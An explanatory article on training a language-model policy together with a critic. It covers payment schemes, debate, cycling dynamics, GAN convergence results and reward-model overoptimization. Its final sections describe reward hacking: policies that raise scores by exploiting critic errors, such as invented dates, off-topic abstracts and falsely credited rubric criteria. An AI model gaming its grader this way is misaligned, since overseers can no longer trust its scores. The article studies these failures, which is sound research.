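# Training a policy and its critic together: oscillation, collapse and critic exploitation

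## What is a co-trained critic, and why not keep it fixed?

In language model training, a critic is a model that learns to find flaws in another model's answers or to score them. The policy is the model that writes the answers and is rewarded for them. Papers also call the policy a generator, actor or prover, and the critic a verifier, discriminator or judge. Co-training means updating both models in the same run, each on data that the other helps to produce. The alternative is a frozen critic, which is not updated while the policy trains against it.

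In reinforcement learning on text, the policy writes an answer to a prompt, a scoring procedure gives the answer a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward is easy to compute when a maths problem has a known solution or a program has tests, but most writing has no known correct answer to compare against. *RLAC* (Wu et al., 2025) reports that a typical eight-sentence biography by Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, contained about 34 separate factual claims, about a third of them false. Checking every claim in every draft is possible but slow, and there is no end to the inputs that might break a program. A critic narrows the search to the claim or input most likely to fail.

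### One round of training

Wu and colleagues' instructions to their critic include a sample biography of Albert Einstein, which is enough to illustrate one round. Its four sentences state that Einstein won the 1921 Nobel Prize for discovering the photoelectric effect, that he was born in New York City, that he developed the theory of relativity, and that his famous equation relates mass and energy.

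1. The policy writes the biography. In the experiments it writes ten drafts per person.
2. The critic reads a draft and returns a reason, the number of the worst sentence, and the false claim in at most eight words. Here it picks sentence 2 and the birth in New York.
3. An outside check, meaning a source of truth that neither model controls, rules on the claim. It first tests whether sentence 2 really makes that claim, because otherwise the critic could invent a falsehood and pin it on the policy. It then looks the claim up in Wikipedia.
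4. Einstein was born in Ulm, so the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0. Had the claim been true, the policy would have earned 1 and the critic 0.
5. The training algorithm updates both models, making the policy's successful drafts and the critic's successful accusations more likely. The next round starts with a changed policy and a changed critic.

The case for checking a single claim is short. Let R(s, a, c) be 1 if answer a to prompt s passes check c, and 0 if it fails. An answer is fully correct only if it passes every check, which is the same as saying that the smallest of all the R values is 1. So only the worst check matters, and the critic's job is to find it. With π for the policy and κ for the critic, training aims at

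max over π, min over κ, of the average of R(s, a, c), where π writes a and κ chooses c.

This equals the original goal only if the critic finds a failing check whenever one exists. Real critics miss some, so a reward of 1 means only that this critic found none in this round. If the critic had objected to sentence 4, for example, the sentence would have passed the lookup, and the policy would have received the full reward with New York still in the text.

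### The update rules

Two algorithms do most of the updating in this literature. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*, samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average:

advantage of answer i = (reward of i − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Answers with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative advantage become less likely. If two of eight answers earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, the two have an advantage of +1.73 and the other six have −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

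Direct preference optimization (DPO) works from pairs. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ and minimise

−log σ( β [ log π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ] ),

where σ is the logistic function, π_ref is a fixed reference model, usually an earlier copy of the policy, and β sets how strongly the reference holds the policy back. The update raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Wu and colleagues use it for both of their models.

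The reference model, a fixed earlier model, also appears in the KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from the reference model's. The policy then maximises reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) instead of the reward alone. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a policy that maximises a learned reward without this term may exploit the reward model's errors. Rafailov and colleagues say more specifically that the penalty keeps the policy among the kinds of answer on which the reward model is accurate. The penalty also preserves variety in the answers.

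### Two relatives of the critic

In actor-critic reinforcement learning, an older family of methods, the "critic" is instead a value estimator, a network that predicts the average reward the policy will earn from a given point. If Einstein biographies usually earn 0.4, a draft that earns 1 did 0.6 better than predicted, and the algorithm reinforces it in proportion to that difference. The estimator doesn't identify flaws or assign rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO uses the group average as the prediction instead, which saves the memory another large model would need.

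Value estimators can destabilise training too. In *EasyPPO*, Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026) excluded answers that hit the length limit from the updates to both networks. The policy was then in effect maximising its reward over only the answers it finished, and the share of unfinished answers climbed towards 100%. This is a fault in what the estimator predicts, and it has little to do with a critic picking the wrong sentence in a biography.

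A reward model trained on human preferences is more like a co-trained critic. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked people to pick the best of four continuations of a text, trained a model to predict the choices, and then trained the policy to score well on that model. In the standard recipe, the reward model is fitted once to a fixed dataset of comparisons, so it is a frozen critic that outputs only a number. In one variant, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting human choices during training and periodically refitted the reward model, which amounts to slow co-training with people as the outside check.

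### Three ways to pay the two models

In the biography game, the critic gains exactly the reward that the policy loses. The critic therefore has a steady incentive to look for errors but none to recognise a sound biography. Because the instructions require it to name exactly one error, a critic given a flawless draft has to flag a true claim as false and lose.

Other designs reward the critic separately for accuracy. In *RL Tango* (Zha et al., 2025), the critic reads a step-by-step maths solution, marks each step as correct or incorrect, and gives a verdict on the whole. It earns 1 when the verdict agrees with the answer key, whether the solution was right or wrong, plus a smaller reward for keeping to the format, so it gains nothing from the policy's failure. The policy earns 1 for a right final answer, and +1/K or −1/K for each of its K steps, depending on the critic's mark. But nothing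 checks the marks on individual steps. The method assumes that a critic which learns to reach the right verdict will also learn to mark the steps well. The critic's leading score on ProcessBench, a test of finding faulty steps, supports this assumption, but doesn't rule out the policy learning to write wrong steps that look right.

Payment can also be cooperative, so that the critic earns when its advice helps. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, train agents on simulated shopping, household tasks, science experiments and web search. The policy attempts a task and receives a score s₀ between 0 and 1. The critic writes eight separate diagnoses, the policy tries again with each, and each new attempt receives a score s₁. The critic's reward for a diagnosis is

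ln[ (1 − s₀ + 0.1) / (1 − s₁ + 0.1) ],

which favours improvements near the top of the scale. Raising a score from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29, while raising it from 0.10 to 0.15 earns about 0.05. A plain difference would pay both the same and leave the critic little reason to hunt for the last subtle fault. Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, similarly build the critic's reward from whether the answer was correct before and after the advice. Cooperative payment does not require co-training: Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, reward a critic for the revisions it leads to and leave the policy untrained.

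Improvement in a draft is an imperfect measure of a critique's quality, because a capable policy may improve the draft while ignoring the critique. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, tested this on writing tasks. A larger critic paired with the same policy wrote critiques that looked better on their own, but the revisions improved little more on average. The revisions improved substantially more when they kept the critiques and used a larger policy. They therefore use a judge model that reads the draft, critique and revision together and gives a score from 1 to 10, based on whether the critique named a real weakness, whether the policy acted on it, and whether that aspect got better. This score trains the critic by GRPO, and revisions that beat their first drafts train the policy by DPO. The method needs no answer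 key, but it relies on the judge's scores being sound. Li and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their own design, because both models learn from one external score. If that score is biased, the critic may learn to give advice that fits the bias, and the policy may follow it.

### Debate, amplification and self-critique

The idea goes back to proposals for supervising systems whose work people cannot judge unaided. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum game in which two agents answer a question and take turns making statements, and a person then decides which agent said the most useful true things. Asked for the best holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that the express service takes two weeks. The judge has to assess only the point the argument has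 reached, not a full comparison of destinations. The proposal relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In an idealised version with perfect players, a judge who can do only quick (polynomial-time) checks can settle any question in PSPACE, a large class of problems that includes perfect play in Go with a limit on turns. The biography critic has the refuting role in this game, and the Wikipedia lookup replaces the human judge.

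*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a different approach, called amplification. A person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to produce the combined answer directly. For example, a person could split the question of how old Einstein was when he won the Nobel Prize into when he was born and when he won. If the model answers March 1879 and December 1921, the combined answer is 42. That is wrong, because the committee held back the 1921 prize and awarded it in November 1922, when Einstein was 43.

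A critic could score this by its final answer or step by step. A score for the final answer shows only that 42 is wrong, while step scores can pass the birth date and the subtraction and flag the date of the award, so the policy can learn what to fix. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025) calls these outcome verification and process verification, and notes that labelling steps by hand takes too much time to be practical. The original version of amplification had no critic. Irving and colleagues suggested adding something close to one by training the model that writes the subquestions against the model that answers them, so that the subquestions expose inconsistencies.

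In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to critiques written by language models. They compared a model's ability to write answers, to tell good answers from bad, and to identify the good ones through its critiques. They also argued that a model should be able to write a good critique and "know" that it is good. A critic that can't tell its sound objections from its empty ones is of limited use to a policy that has to act on them.

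### A stale critic or a moving target

The policy's errors change as it trains, so a frozen critic may miss new ones, although freezing it would make all of this simpler. Li and colleagues collected failed attempts from early, middle and late in training on the same held-out tasks, had another model describe the cause of each failure, and mapped the descriptions by similarity. The clusters moved during training, most clearly in shopping and search, so training was replacing old kinds of mistake with new ones as well as removing mistakes. The same could happen with the Einstein biography. Its first sentence is also wrong about the photoelectric effect, which Einstein explained but Heinrich Hertz had already observed in 1887. A critic that can catch wrong birthplaces may well miss this error, which would remain after the policy learned to get birthplaces right.

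Li and colleagues also measured the effect of freezing the critic. With a four-billion-parameter policy, freezing cut the score on the science tasks from 82.88 to 68.58, below the 79.14 that ordinary GRPO reached with no critic. On the search tasks the frozen critic still helped, scoring 40.25 against 33.25 without one. Over two base models and four environments, the frozen critic did worse than the updated one in all eight comparisons but better than no critic in five. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the critic's error rate, which counts both wrongly passed and wrongly rejected answers. The rate rose while the policy improved against a frozen critic and fell when both models trained together.

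A KL penalty can keep the policy close to the answers that a frozen critic judges accurately, but Wu and colleagues point out that such constraints also limit exploration. Shao and colleagues instead retrained their reward model periodically on fresh answers from the current policy. They mixed in 10% of older data using a simple replay buffer, a store of earlier answers that stays in the critic's training data.

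But once the critic changes, the policy no longer has a fixed goal. The biography that received a reward of 1 last week, because the critic overlooked the photoelectric effect, receives 0 this week even though its text is the same. A falling reward may mean that the policy got worse or that the critic got better, and you can't tell which from the reward curve alone. Christiano and colleagues described their model as one that "chases this moving target", and it learned five small algorithmic tasks with at worst a modest slowdown compared with training on the true answers. But their target was always a slightly better version of the model itself. When the critic is instead rewarded for making the policy fail, it is much less obvious that training will converge. Irving and colleagues were somewhat hopeful because self-play had succeeded in board games, but they knew of no theory that explained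 why it should converge.

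## Why do a policy and its critic go round in circles instead of settling?

A game with two choices for each player is enough to show the problem. Suppose every biography the policy writes contains one false claim, either about a place (flaw A) or about a date (flaw B), and the critic has time to check only one kind of claim. The policy chooses flaw A with probability 1/2 + x, and the critic looks for A with probability 1/2 + y. The critic catches the error when both choose A or both choose B, which happens with probability

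(1/2 + x)(1/2 + y) + (1/2 − x)(1/2 − y) = 1/2 + 2xy.

The critic's reward rises with this number and the policy's falls. At x = 0 and y = 0, both models choose at random and the critic catches half the errors. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a point where neither model can do better by changing alone. Ordinary gradient training moves away from it.

### The two-flaw game, step by step

The catch rate has slope 2y in x and slope 2x in y. The policy moves down its slope and the critic moves up. If both move at once with a step size of 0.05, then

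new x = x − 0.1y
new y = y + 0.1x.

If training starts at x = 0.1 and y = 0, the policy gets a place wrong in 60% of biographies and the critic checks both kinds of claim equally often. The critic gains by checking places more, so y rises. The policy then gains by moving its errors to dates, so x falls. After 16 steps x is back at about 0, its balance value, but the critic now checks places 61% of the time, so the policy keeps moving its errors to dates. The critic then shifts its checks towards dates and overshoots too. After about 63 steps, the pair has circled the balance point once.

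Each lap is wider than the last. Squaring and adding the two update rules gives

(new x)² + (new y)² = 1.01 (x² + y²),

so the squared distance from balance grows by 1% a step. The distance itself goes from 0.1 to about 0.16 after 100 steps and to 0.5 after about 324. A few steps later the critic looks for A every time, and from then on each model swings between almost always and almost never choosing A. Smaller steps slow the spiral without reversing it. A lap at step size 0.05 adds 37% to the distance, and a lap at 0.025 adds 17%.

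The cycling is hardly visible in the reward at first. During the first cycle, the probability that the critic checks places ranges from about 37% to 61%, but the catch rate stays within two percentage points of 50%.

Updating the policy and critic in turn helps somewhat. If the policy moves first and the critic's update uses the policy's new position, x² + y² − 0.1xy stays constant, which keeps the orbit bounded. From the same start, the distance from the origin stays between about 0.098 and 0.103, so the pair neither spirals out nor settles.

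The orbit shrinks only if something pulls the models towards balance. Subtracting (λ/2)x² from the policy's reward and (λ/2)y² from the critic's provides this pull. Each simultaneous step then multiplies the squared distance from balance by (1 − 0.05λ)² + 0.01, which is below 1 once the strength λ exceeds about 0.10. With λ = 0.2, the distance falls from 0.1 to about 0.06 in 100 steps. The threshold is roughly twice the step size, so a weaker pull is enough when the steps are smaller.

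A KL penalty pulls in this way too, but towards a reference model, which is unlikely to be at the balance point. A stronger pull therefore makes the pair settle faster but further from balance. Suppose the reference policy chooses A 80% of the time, while the critic's pull is still towards 50%. With λ = 1, the pair settles quickly, with the policy choosing A 56% of the time and the critic looking for it 62% of the time. With λ = 0.2, it takes longer but settles much closer to balance, at 50.3% and 53.0%.

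### What GAN research found

This problem first became familiar from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which a generator produces images and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced GANs in 2014 and showed that, if both networks can represent any function, the game between them has a single equilibrium, where the generator matches the distribution of the real data and the discriminator can't tell generated images from real ones. The existence of this equilibrium doesn't guarantee that training reaches it.

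Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, showed that GAN training may not converge, using an example as small as the two-flaw game. All the real data sit at the number 0, the generator puts all its output at a number θ, and the discriminator scores any point by multiplying it by a slope ψ. The training objective depends only on the product ψθ, just as the catch rate depends only on xy. They proved that when the generator and discriminator update simultaneously, they move away from the equilibrium at any learning rate. In their experiments, alternating updates produced stable cycles. When the generator reaches the real data, the discriminator's slope is at its steepest and pushes the generator past them.

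Their remedy is a gradient penalty, a term in the discriminator's loss that grows with how steeply its score changes around the data. In the small example the penalty is (γ/2)ψ², which pulls on the discriminator alone. Mescheder and colleagues proved that training then converges from nearby starting points if the learning rate is small enough. (Pulling only the critic also works in the two-flaw game, although the threshold doubles to about 0.20.) Adding random noise to the real and generated data has a similar effect. On large image datasets, training was stable with the penalty but quickly collapsed onto a few kinds of image without it.

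Training the critic faster than the policy, so that it can keep up, does not stop the cycling in either example. Heusel and colleagues proved in 2017 that GANs trained at two speeds converge, but they assumed that the best discriminator changes smoothly as the generator changes. The small example violates that assumption, and Mescheder and colleagues found that two speeds did not help there. The two-flaw game violates it too, because the best critic switches abruptly from always looking for A to always looking for B as x falls below 0. The orbit in that game spirals outward at any combination of speeds.

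Optimistic gradients do better. Each model steps along twice its current gradient minus its previous one, which amounts to extrapolating the opponent's next step. In the two-flaw game, even without any pull, the squared distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 1% a step after the first few steps, instead of growing by 1%.

Comparing answers in pairs doesn't remove the cycle by itself. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) analyses a discriminator that compares a real example with a generated one instead of scoring each alone. In the one-parameter example, this changes the objective only by a constant, so the gradients are the same and training still runs in circles. With a penalty added, training converges locally, as it does when each example is scored alone.

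### What does not carry over to text

A GAN's generator is trained using how the discriminator's score would change with each pixel. A text policy samples separate words, so it receives one number per answer and has to estimate its gradient from which answers scored well. Two methods for stabilising GANs, penalising the score's slope between neighbouring images and adding a little noise to every pixel, have no direct counterpart for text. The usual substitute is a KL penalty, which acts on the policy's probabilities.

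Sampling also disturbs a pair that has reached balance. A batch of eight biographies from a perfectly balanced policy splits evenly between the two flaws only 27% of the time. Any other split moves the critic off balance, and the policy then responds.

The convergence theorems are also local, meaning they apply only to a pair that starts close to an equilibrium, and they assume the generator can reproduce the real data exactly. Nobody has shown that either condition holds for a language model at the start of reinforcement learning.

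A bigger difference is that, at balance, a GAN's output matches the data, whereas every biography in the two-flaw game still contains an error and the critic misses half of these errors. A real policy can also write a biography with no error, which does better than either flaw whatever the critic does. So one would expect cycling mainly where the policy finds it easier to switch between errors than to remove them.

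### RARO: learning from expert answers

In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) encountered these dynamics in language models and tested what limits them. Their method, RARO, has no source of truth other than a dataset of questions with expert answers. The policy reasons about a question and answers it. The critic reasons about this answer and the expert's together, then either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. One language model plays both roles and learns from both kinds of output in the same batch.

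The critic gets a reward of 1 for picking out the expert's answer, and the policy gets 1 when the critic picks the policy's answer by mistake. In the mathematics tasks, if the critic calls a tie, it gets 0.55 and the policy gets 0.6. A critic that is less than 55% sure does better by calling a tie than by guessing. The tie option matters most when the policy is about as good as the expert, because without it the critic could only guess, and the policy's reward would be 0 or 1 at random.

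The theory behind RARO comes from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. For any reward r, the policy that maximises r minus a KL penalty of strength β gives answer a to question q a probability proportional to

π_ref(a | q) · exp( r(a, q) / β ).

Cai and colleagues look for the r under which this policy makes the expert answers most likely. The gradient for adjusting r is

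(1/β) × (average gradient of r on expert answers − average gradient of r on policy answers),

so training raises the reward for expert answers and lowers it for the policy's. Once the two sets of answers are alike, the terms cancel and the reward stops moving. But the formula requires a policy that has fully adapted to the current reward. The algorithm puts in the policy as it stands, after whatever updates it has had so far. That substitution brings back the two-flaw game, in which each model responds to an opponent that is itself still moving.

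The results were still good. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 54.4%. Training directly on the expert answers gave 40.7%, and reinforcement learning with a checker gave 57.7%. On DeepMath, a set of general math problems, a model with seven billion parameters reached 57.5%, compared with 49.3% for the best rival method without a checker and 66.2% with one.

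Cai and colleagues then removed one component at a time, using the 1.5-billion model on DeepMath.

| Version of RARO | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Complete | 41.3% |
| Separate models for policy and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic scores each answer alone | 36.9% |
| Critic gives its verdict without reasoning | 35.9% |
| No replay buffer | 35.4% |

The replay buffer, which stores all earlier policy answers, made the largest difference. In the complete method, half of the critic's training prompts come from the buffer and half from the current policy. Without the buffer, the critic's reward began to swing severely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic defaulted to calling ties. Every answer then earns the policy the same reward of 0.6, so GRPO has nothing to learn from. The final accuracy without the buffer was no better than the 35.7% from training on the expert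 answers directly. Even that result may be overstated, because Cai and colleagues generally evaluated the checkpoint with the best validation score, which could date from before the collapse.

One explanation for the swings is that the critic forgets. GAN researchers had already found that a discriminator can lose the ability to recognise old fakes, which lets the generator return to them. In RARO, the policy similarly cycled through a fixed set of tricks, each of which worked again once the critic had forgotten it.

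A replay buffer would not make the two-flaw game settle. If half of the critic's data came from past cycles, in which places and dates were wrong equally often, the critic would take steps about half as large, but the squared distance from balance would still grow by about 0.5% a step. The critic in that game can only check one kind of claim at a time, so it has no earlier skill for replay to preserve. A language model can learn to check places and dates in the same reading, and replay preserves the older skill while the newer one develops. The success of the buffer in RARO therefore suggests that much of the cycling there came from forgetting, which is easier to fix than a game with no stable resting point.

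The other ablations point to different problems. When the critic could not reason before giving its verdict, it called a tie every time. Scoring answers one at a time made the policy's reward much noisier, presumably because the critic had no expert answer to compare against. So pairing was useful in RARO even though it can't stop the one-parameter GAN from circling. Ties were also frequent in healthy runs, where the critic settled at calling a tie about 70% of the time after some 150 steps, and the policy could still learn from the remaining verdicts.

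The smaller differences between these versions are less certain. Each accuracy has a margin of about 1.9 points from chance in a test of 635 problems. That margin doesn't include variation between training runs, which can be large in adversarial training. The 1.9-point gap for separate models could easily be noise, but the 5.9-point gap for the replay buffer is less likely to be, especially as the training curves show the collapse directly.

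The complete method trained steadily on Countdown and DeepMath but not on poetry, where the expert answers were about 40,000 published poems. On that task, the rewards of both models oscillated throughout training, as did the validation score, although it trended upward overall. The final seven-billion-parameter model beat the expert poem in 25.0% of comparisons judged by GPT-5, compared with 5.9% for a model trained directly on the poems. Cai and colleagues leave open whether the oscillations reflect harmful instability or a task with many equally good styles. The second possibility fits the two-flaw game, because the policy can stop cycling on a mathematics problem by answering correctly, whereas a poem has no correct answer. But the stable curves come from 1.5-billion-parameter models and the unstable ones from a seven-billion-parameter model, with different weights on the two losses,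 so the task may not be the whole explanation.

Not every decline comes from co-training. On Countdown, a three-billion-parameter model got worse late in training both under RARO and under ordinary reinforcement learning with a checker.

### Swings that come with progress

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) helps explain the poetry result and works at a much larger scale. It trains a critic to estimate the probability that an answer comes from a reference set and not from the policy, and uses that probability as the policy's only reward. On four-digit multiplication, the critic's accuracy fell towards 50% as the policy improved, much as GAN theory predicts. Each problem has only one right answer, so the critic can't tell a correct answer by the policy from the reference. With a four-billion-parameter critic, the policy reached 94.9%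 accuracy, about the same as the 93.8% from training on exact correctness.

The hardest task was to write a grant abstract from its title. The policy had 32 billion parameters and the critic 235 billion. The critic's accuracy on current abstracts repeatedly fell and recovered, but its accuracy on replayed abstracts stayed high. Old tricks therefore kept failing, and each new dip meant that the policy had found a new one, whereas in the two-flaw game an old trick works again in every cycle. Bou and colleagues regard the pattern as a moving curriculum, and measurements outside the game support this view. Five other language models, asked to spot the generated abstract in a pair, chose the real one by mistake at most 4% of the time before training and about 35% of the time at the end. For human experts the rate rose from 44% to 55%, with a margin of nine points on the later figure.

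Three measures were meant to keep this run stable. Each critic update included 512 abstracts from the previous 500 batches, the critic skipped updates while it was winning too easily, and the reward came from a slowly moving average of the critic's weights. Averaging introduces a delay, which in the two-flaw game makes the spiral worse because the policy responds to an out-of-date critic. But it probably helps here by smoothing out noise. Because all three measures were used together, we can't tell which of them mattered, and outside judges' error rate still rose and fell sharply during training. Bou and colleagues list stability among the method's remaining weaknesses.

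In a related task, the policy had to write research abstracts, and the reference set was biomedical. With a frozen critic, Claude Haiku 4.5, the reward climbed steadily, but at the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters, which is outside the biomedical field. With a co-trained critic, nearly all the abstracts were in the right field and they stayed varied, though the reward moved in a sawtooth. A smooth reward curve can therefore accompany worse output than a jagged one, although the comparison isn't clean because the frozen critic was a different model and gave only a yes-or-no reward.

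### A proof of convergence and its gaps

None of these experiments guarantees that training will settle. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) offers a proof for a related game. The critic is a process reward model, which marks single steps of a solution as right or wrong. The policy takes a correct step from a worked solution and rewrites it as a wrong step that looks right. A rule-based outside check then compares the new step with the original, using symbolic algebra, numerical tests, units and similarity of wording.

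The critic earns 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. The policy earns 1 for a wrong step that the critic passes, 0 for a wrong step that the critic catches, and −1 if its step is still correct.

In one problem, a die's faces change after the first roll. Early in training, the policy miscounted the odd faces. Later it correctly calculated the chances in the two cases, 2/6 and 1/6, but averaged them with equal weight to get 1/4. The cases have probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 respectively, so the correct answer is 2/9.

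The convergence argument has three parts:

1. Both models' rewards include a KL penalty towards their starting point and a bonus for entropy, meaning randomness in the output. These terms make each model's reward strongly concave in its own output probabilities. Against a fixed opponent, each model then has a single best strategy.
2. From this, Juneja and colleagues infer that the combined gradient field F is strongly monotone, meaning that ⟨F(z) − F(z′), z − z′⟩ ≥ μ‖z − z′‖² for some μ > 0 and any two pairs of strategies z and z′. Following the gradients then brings any two starting points closer together.
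3. If F also changes at a limited rate, optimistic gradient steps converge to the only equilibrium, and the bound on the remaining distance shrinks by a constant factor at each step.

Concavity does not imply monotonicity in general. For example, the two-flaw game can be changed so that both models earn a reward whenever the critic looks for the flaw that the policy chose, and each has a pull of 0.01 towards balance. Each model's reward is then strongly concave in its own probability, but a small push away from balance sends the pair to a corner where both always choose A or both always choose B. The game therefore has more than one equilibrium, and the gradients lead away from the balanced one. Concavity does imply monotonicity in the original game, because the models' interests are exactly opposed and the cross-effects cancel.

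The game that Juneja and colleagues study lies in between. Catching a wrong step instead of passing it raises the critic's payoff by 2 and lowers the policy's by only 1. When the policy's step is still correct, the verdict affects only the critic's payoff. The cross-effects therefore cancel only in part, and the pull from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus has to outweigh what remains. Both had a strength of 0.01 in the experiments, and the proof doesn't establish that this is enough.

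Even a repaired proof would apply only to tables of output probabilities, whereas training adjusts a network's weights, in which the reward is not concave. Training also uses sampled gradients. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge the first limitation in a footnote and do not claim to find the equilibrium. They also argue that the penalties prevent collapse, because every possible output keeps some probability. But the policy can still collapse in practice. At these penalty strengths, if two errors start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward, the optimal policy makes that error about 150 times as likely as the other.

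The experiments support the method better than the proof does. Juneja and colleagues used the critic to guide other models through five mathematics benchmarks. With GPT-OSS-20B as the solver, average accuracy on three of them was 85.2%. It fell to 79.2% with ordinary gradients instead of optimistic ones, to 80.9% without the entropy bonus, and to 78.4% with both changes. These differences are consistent with the theory, but they reflect the finished critic's performance and don't show whether the weaker versions cycled during training. All the versions presumably also benefited from a form of replay, since the critic trained on wrong steps from past and current versions of the policy.

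Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 points over the strongest earlier critic, which learned from data gathered by tree search, but their individual scores for four solvers on five benchmarks show an average gain of about 2.3 points. On MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training data, the new critic tied with the older one for one solver and did slightly worse for the other three. The gains came from less familiar problems, where one would hope that training on a changing supply of errors would help. They were largest on OlympiadBench, averaging about 5 points.

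The critic could still learn only from errors that the policy produced. It accepted one solution that applied the alternating series test to a series whose terms do not alternate, and another that used Jensen's inequality on a function that is not concave throughout. Juneja and colleagues suspect that their eight-billion-parameter policy struggled to generate mistakes of this kind.

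## How does a policy exploit its critic, and does updating the critic stop it?

A policy can also exploit a critic that never changes, raising its score by using the critic's errors instead of giving better answers. Suppose a frozen critic has learned from ordinary biographies, in which precise dates tend to go with careful research, and gives a draft a higher score for each date in it. At first the policy adds dates it knows, and the biographies improve. When it runs out of those, invented dates still raise the score, so training makes them more likely. The score keeps rising while the biographies get worse. Overoptimization begins when true quality starts to fall. The policy need not be trying to deceive anyone, since the algorithm reinforces whatever scored well.

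### The overoptimization curve

Finding the turning point requires a measure of true quality throughout training, and human ratings cost too much to collect that often. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They froze the smaller models and optimized against them while tracking the large model's score.

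The simplest way to optimize against a critic is to sample n answers and keep the one it scores highest. This moves the distribution of answers away from the original policy by a KL divergence of

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, true quality, counted from zero at the start, follows the curve

true quality = d(a − bd).

Here a is the rate at which quality rises at first, and b measures how quickly exploitation reduces the gain. With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.1, keeping the best of 4 answers gives d = 0.8 and a quality of 0.73, while keeping the best of 1,000 gives d = 2.4 and a quality of 1.84. Quality peaks at 2.5 when d = 5. At d = 10 all the gain is gone, and beyond that the selected answers are worse than ones picked at random.

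With these values, reaching the peak would take about 200 billion samples. The real curves turned down much sooner, especially for small critics, which had a larger b. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula on up to 1,000 samples per question, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, at which point d is about 3.2.

For reinforcement learning, the best fit was d(a − b log d), with its own values of a and b. Quality declines more gently on this curve, returning to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance instead of twice. A KL penalty did not improve true quality at any given distance. It made the policy stop sooner, much like ending training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

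Two kinds of critic error produce the curve. If the critic's score is true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, then on average only half of any gain in score is a gain in quality. This noise slows the improvement but can't reverse it. Quality falls only if the critic's errors grow as the answers become less like its training data. For example, if longer answers are better throughout the training data, the critic keeps rewarding length where more text no longer helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the b term to errors like this.

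More training data for the critic pushes the limit out only slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) finds that the best achievable quality grows roughly as

√( min( log M, K ) ),

where M is the number of comparisons the critic learned from and K is the KL divergence that the policy may use up. Once K exceeds about log M, moving further gains nothing. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, which raises the ceiling by only about 41%.

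A better critic does not always resist exploitation for longer. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trained policies with four billion parameters against graders of the same size. Among graders that reason before giving a verdict, the policy paired with a grader trained for grading peaked at 803 Elo points on a separate gold-standard rating, then fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, the policy paired with an off-the-shelf grader without this training was at 542. Among graders that give only a verdict, the policy paired with the trained grader stayed ahead throughout.

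### How much new credit is false

A single score doesn't show which errors the policy exploits. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these errors one at a time. A policy with seven billion parameters answered medical and science questions, each with a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria for a good answer. A frozen grader decided which criteria an answer met, and the policy's reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

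Every 25 steps, a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the current policy's answers on the same criteria. The panel had no influence on training. Mahmoud and colleagues then computed

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

A criterion is newly credited if the grader accepts it now but did not at the previous checkpoint. If the grader newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects 39 of them, the rate is 39%.

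| | Weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong grader (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training, medical | 83% | 92% |
| Agreement with the panel before training, science | 76% | 92% |
| Exploitation rate, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end, the panel judged about two thirds of the weak grader's new medical credit to be false. The actual rates of false credit are probably higher, because the panel counts a credit as false only if every member rejects it.

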